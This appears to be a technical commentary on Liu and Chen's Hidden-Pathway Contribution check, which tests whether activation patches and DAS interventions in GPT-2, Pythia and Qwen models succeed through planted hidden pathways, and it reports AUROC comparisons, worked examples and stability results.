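### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), a check on the layers after the patch. The researcher computes it in three steps, without using the labels.

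The researcher first runs the model on natural prompts, groups the runs by answer, and records the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1 per cent of values. After an intervention, the researcher notes the model's answer and repeats the patched run while clamping the neurons: any neuron outside its range for that answer moves to the nearest end of the range. The clamping proceeds layer by layer, so each layer receives input that already reflects the clamps before it. The last step is to measure how much of the margin has gone:

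HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median natural |LD|

Suppose the target prompt is about a king and the patch should make the model answer "she". After the patch, the logit of "she" is 3 above that of "he". One neuron's output stays between −0.1 and 0.3 in natural runs that end in "she", but reaches 2.3 in the patched run. Each unit of its output adds 2 to the logit difference. Clamping the output to 0.3 therefore lowers the difference by 4, to −1, and the model answers "he" again. If the median natural margin is 3.2, HPC is 4/3.2, or 1.25.

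Suppose instead that ten such neurons each rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Together they also add 4 to the logit difference (10 × 0.2 × 2), but none leaves its range, so clamping changes nothing. HPC is therefore zero, even if the ten neurons never rise together on natural prompts.

Two variants address this by projecting each later layer's activation before clamping. The more local one projects onto a PCA surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations from runs with the same answer. That could lower the ten neurons' activations again if no natural run resembles the combination. Another variant clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of natural runs with the same answer.

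Divergence that has no effect on later layers has an HPC of zero by construction. Liu and Chen first confirmed this on a small synthetic network with ten classes. They set each check's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway. At those thresholds, the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and local-PCA distances also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless changes. Grant and colleagues' test, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to natural ones, flagged 4 per cent, and HPC flagged none.

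### Scores on the language models

The table gives AUROCs for wrong-mechanism successes on the gender task. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Model | Local PCA, visible | HPC, visible | Local PCA, in-range | HPC, in-range | HPC with local projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
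| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same results as local PCA, with values from 0.21 to 0.46 across the two measures on this task. Successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that did not. Distrusting small distances instead would not be safe either, because both measures reached 0.62 on the agreement task in Pythia-6.9B.

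Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's library uses to flag patches, was inconsistent. It scored between 0.60 and 0.82 in GPT-2 but between 0.32 and 0.38 for the visible families on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B. The test from Grant and colleagues had done nearly as well as HPC on the synthetic network. In the language models, it scored 0.87 for silent pathways on agreement in GPT-2 but 0.23 for in-range pathways on gender in Pythia-1.4B.

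For visible pathways, HPC scored from 0.82 to 1.00 across all models and both tasks. The perfect score comes from the agreement task in GPT-2, which had only 24 wrong-mechanism successes, so the gender results are better evidence. Liu and Chen also tested a plain distance measured in the later layers without clamping anything. On the gender task, it scored between 0.57 and 0.90 for visible pathways, below HPC in every case. Measuring in later layers therefore helps, and measuring the effect on the answer helps further.

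### Why a near-natural activation can mislead

An intervention can switch on a unit that is normally off while barely changing the distance to the nearest natural activation. Suppose that distance is 20, and the intervention adds a step of 2 at right angles to the gap. The distance grows only to 20.1. But if natural activations have a standard deviation of 0.4 in the direction of the step, the step covers five standard deviations, enough to switch on a unit whose threshold lies just outside the natural range.

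Mahalanobis distance should detect such steps, but Liu and Chen's version measures natural variation in only 200 directions and treats every other direction as if it varied as much as the least variable of the 200. It therefore understates the size of steps along the directions that vary least, which may be one reason for its uneven results.

The mix of strengths probably also matters. The figures below are invented. One intervention overshoots along the direction the model uses, while the other is a small edit trained to change the answer.

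| | Overshoot, α = 4 | Small trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | large | small |
| Logit difference with the pathways off | 6 | −1 |
| Added by the planted pathways | 8 | 3 |
| Logit difference with the pathways on | 14 | 2 |
| Answer flips when the pathways are off | no | yes |
| HPC, with a median natural margin of 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.94 |

The overshoot activates the planted units strongly, but it also strengthens the natural signal enough to succeed without them. Only the trained edit succeeds through the wrong mechanism, and it has the smaller distance. A benchmark with many large overshoots and many small trained edits could therefore push the AUROC of a distance measure below 0.5.

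Liu and Chen's other set of scores fits this explanation. When they compared pathway-dominated interventions with all others, including failed ones, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.74 for silent pathways on the gender task in GPT-2. Among successes, with the answer flip as the label, it scored 0.38. Distance gives some information about whether an intervention has activated the planted units, but it's a poor guide to whether a particular success depended on them. The exact score would change with a different mix of strengths.

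### Where HPC resembles the label

A silent unit's natural range is zero to zero, so clamping it to that range is almost exactly what Liu and Chen did to define the label. They acknowledge this and treat that family as a sanity check. More generally, HPC tests for neurons outside their usual range, and three of the four families put neurons there. High scores on those three are expected if HPC works as designed, and they don't measure how well it would do on a pathway that nobody planted.

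Despite this resemblance, HPC scored only about 0.83 for silent pathways on the gender task in GPT-2. The invented overshoot and trained edit suggest why. HPC measures how much margin is lost, while the label depends on whether the answer flips, so the overshoot gets 2.5 and the wrong-mechanism success only 0.94. When the label was instead the pathways' share of the margin, over all interventions, HPC scored 1.00. Scoring an intervention by whether its answer survives the clamping would match the flip label more closely, but none of Liu and Chen's four variants does this.

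HPC also covers the same part of the model in which the planted pathways act, the MLP neurons at the final token. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, to save computation, HPC covered only every second MLP layer after the patch but always included the layer with the planted units. A researcher with an unmodified model would not know which layer to include. HPC would also miss a route through attention heads or earlier tokens, which matters for patches such as the one at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example.

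### Pathways that stay in range

The in-range family is the more informative test because it removes the unit-level signal that HPC relies on. Range clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models across both tasks. Local projection scored higher, between 0.73 and 0.85, on both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed near chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

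The score also depended on the random seed, which changes the split of the prompts, the planted directions and the starting point of the DAS training. With local projection, the three seeds' average scores for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 0.73 to 0.94.

Agreement in GPT-2 was an exception, since range clamping scored 0.94 without any projection. This may be because the planted signal keeps each neuron within its range over all benchmark prompts, while HPC uses the range for prompts with one particular answer. A neuron can be within the first range and outside the second. Even there, HPC exceeded 1 for only 1.5 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes, so a researcher using 1 as the cut-off would have missed nearly all of them despite the good ranking.

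### What trained interventions find

The DAS loss depends only on the output, so a direction that reaches a planted pathway can score as well in training as one that carries the model's own signal. On the gender task, with visible pathways present during training, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family. The range in GPT-2 was 90 to 95 per cent. DAS produced the intended answer about 90 per cent of the time in GPT-2, so its usual measure of success would not have revealed the problem.

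These percentages use the weaker label, so some of the interventions might have succeeded even with the pathways off. The problem was also much smaller in other settings. For in-range pathways on the gender task in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent of DAS successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task in the same model, the figure was at most 7.1 per cent for any family. Liu and Chen conclude that DAS exploits hidden pathways when these are easier to use than the natural mechanism. The difference between the tasks fits this conclusion, but they did not test it by varying the strength of the planted units.

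The planted pathways account for nearly all of restricted DAS's success in the modified models. In unmodified GPT-2, it succeeded in 1.3 per cent of gender cases. With visible pathways, it succeeded in 12 to 26 per cent, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated.

Liu and Chen then tried to keep DAS away from the planted pathways by adding a penalty to the loss. Unlike Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, this penalty applies to the MLP activations in later layers. It is proportional to the distance between those activations and a subspace fitted to natural runs with the intended answer.

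The table covers the gender task in GPT-2, with patches after layer 2 and pathways at layer 4. "Dominated" is the share of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Family | DAS: success | Dominated | With penalty: success | Dominated | Restricted DAS: success | With penalty: success | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98% | 98.5% | 87% | 4.5% | 52.5% | 41% | 100% |
| Hijack | 94% | 100% | 88% | 4.7% | 66% | 17% | 100% |
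| Distributed | 96% | 100% | 89% | 4.5% | 34.5% | 30% | 92.3% |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty lowers the success rate, but almost all of the remaining successes use the model's own route. For restricted DAS, the penalty makes successes rarer but no more trustworthy, because the excluded directions include the model's own route. Liu and Chen advise against relying on success in a restricted subspace even with the penalty.

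The result is encouraging for ordinary DAS, but it comes from one pair of layers, 200 interventions of each kind per family and the smallest of the four models. It also provides no evidence about in-range pathways on this task. None of the ordinary DAS successes for that family were pathway-dominated in these runs even without the penalty, so the penalty had nothing to correct.

### The search in unmodified models

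Planted pathways show what a check can detect, but not how often trained models have hidden pathways of their own. To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen ran the interventions on the original models and counted the successes with an HPC above 1, where clamping removes more than a typical natural margin. They also included the name task.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions exceeded 1. In GPT-2, no full patch or mean-difference intervention did, even at strengths of up to 5. Restricted DAS sometimes succeeded often, but none of those successes exceeded 1. In the name task in GPT-2, Liu and Chen excluded only the four directions along which the activations vary most, and restricted DAS succeeded in 12.3 per cent of cases (210 successes). In Pythia-6.9B, with one such direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times. The most likely explanation is that the real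 signal extends beyond the few excluded directions.

In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 caught 80 to 94 per cent of known wrong-mechanism successes for the visible families, but at most 2.6 per cent for the in-range family. In Pythia-6.9B, it caught 1 of 1,182 in-range cases. At that rate, it would have flagged about two of the 2,232 successes even if all of them had used in-range pathways. The absence of flags is therefore good evidence against pathways like the visible ones at the final token, but almost no evidence against in-range pathways.

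By contrast, when Liu and Chen applied restricted DAS at the final token in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on agreement depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. They call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that they could switch off to confirm the result. Later components can also compensate for the clamping, so the lost margin is only an estimate of how much the answer depended on the clamped neurons.

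The reference prompts for the agreement task use only 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions in fixed templates, so a neuron can leave its range on these prompts and still be within its range on ordinary text. A researcher could look for sentences that naturally bring the same neurons to the same values. If the neurons also support the choice between "is" and "are" in those sentences, the pathway is not hidden in the usual sense.

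The 30 per cent figure also comes from interventions that most researchers would not use. Restricted DAS excludes the directions most likely to carry the signal, and the standard interventions in the same model did not rely on unusual neuron values to a comparable degree. The figure is a reason to be careful with trained subspaces in larger models, but it is not evidence that 30 per cent of ordinary patches are misleading.

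### How stable the scores are

The AUROCs reported so far give equal weight to every configuration with at least five wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen also ranked the interventions within each configuration and pooled the ranks. For visible pathways on the gender task in GPT-2, this lowered HPC's AUROC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Pooling ranks can by itself lower an AUROC, because the same rank means different things in a configuration with many wrong-mechanism successes and one with few. But a researcher who applies a common percentile cut-off to many experiments should expect performance closer to the lower figures.

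Running the same code on a different graphics processor also changed the results. In one GPT-2 configuration with silent pathways, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for HPC and from 0.72 to 0.51 for Grant and colleagues' test. Liu and Chen attribute this to small numerical differences that lead DAS to different directions. An AUROC difference of 0.1 between two checks in a single configuration is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

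The broad pattern was more stable. With two further seeds and longer DAS training on the gender task in GPT-2, local PCA scored between 0.31 and 0.39 for visible pathways and HPC between 0.86 and 0.93. In a smaller run on Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version, HPC scored 0.85 and 0.92 for hijack pathways, and nearest-neighbour distance again scored below 0.5.

Liu and Chen did all of these runs themselves, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A replication would be more informative if its planted pathways differed from those HPC can detect, for example by running through attention heads or earlier tokens, and if the task had more than two answers. HPC compares each neuron with natural runs that gave the same answer, so a task with thousands of possible answers would need either enough natural runs for each answer or a different way of grouping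 the runs.
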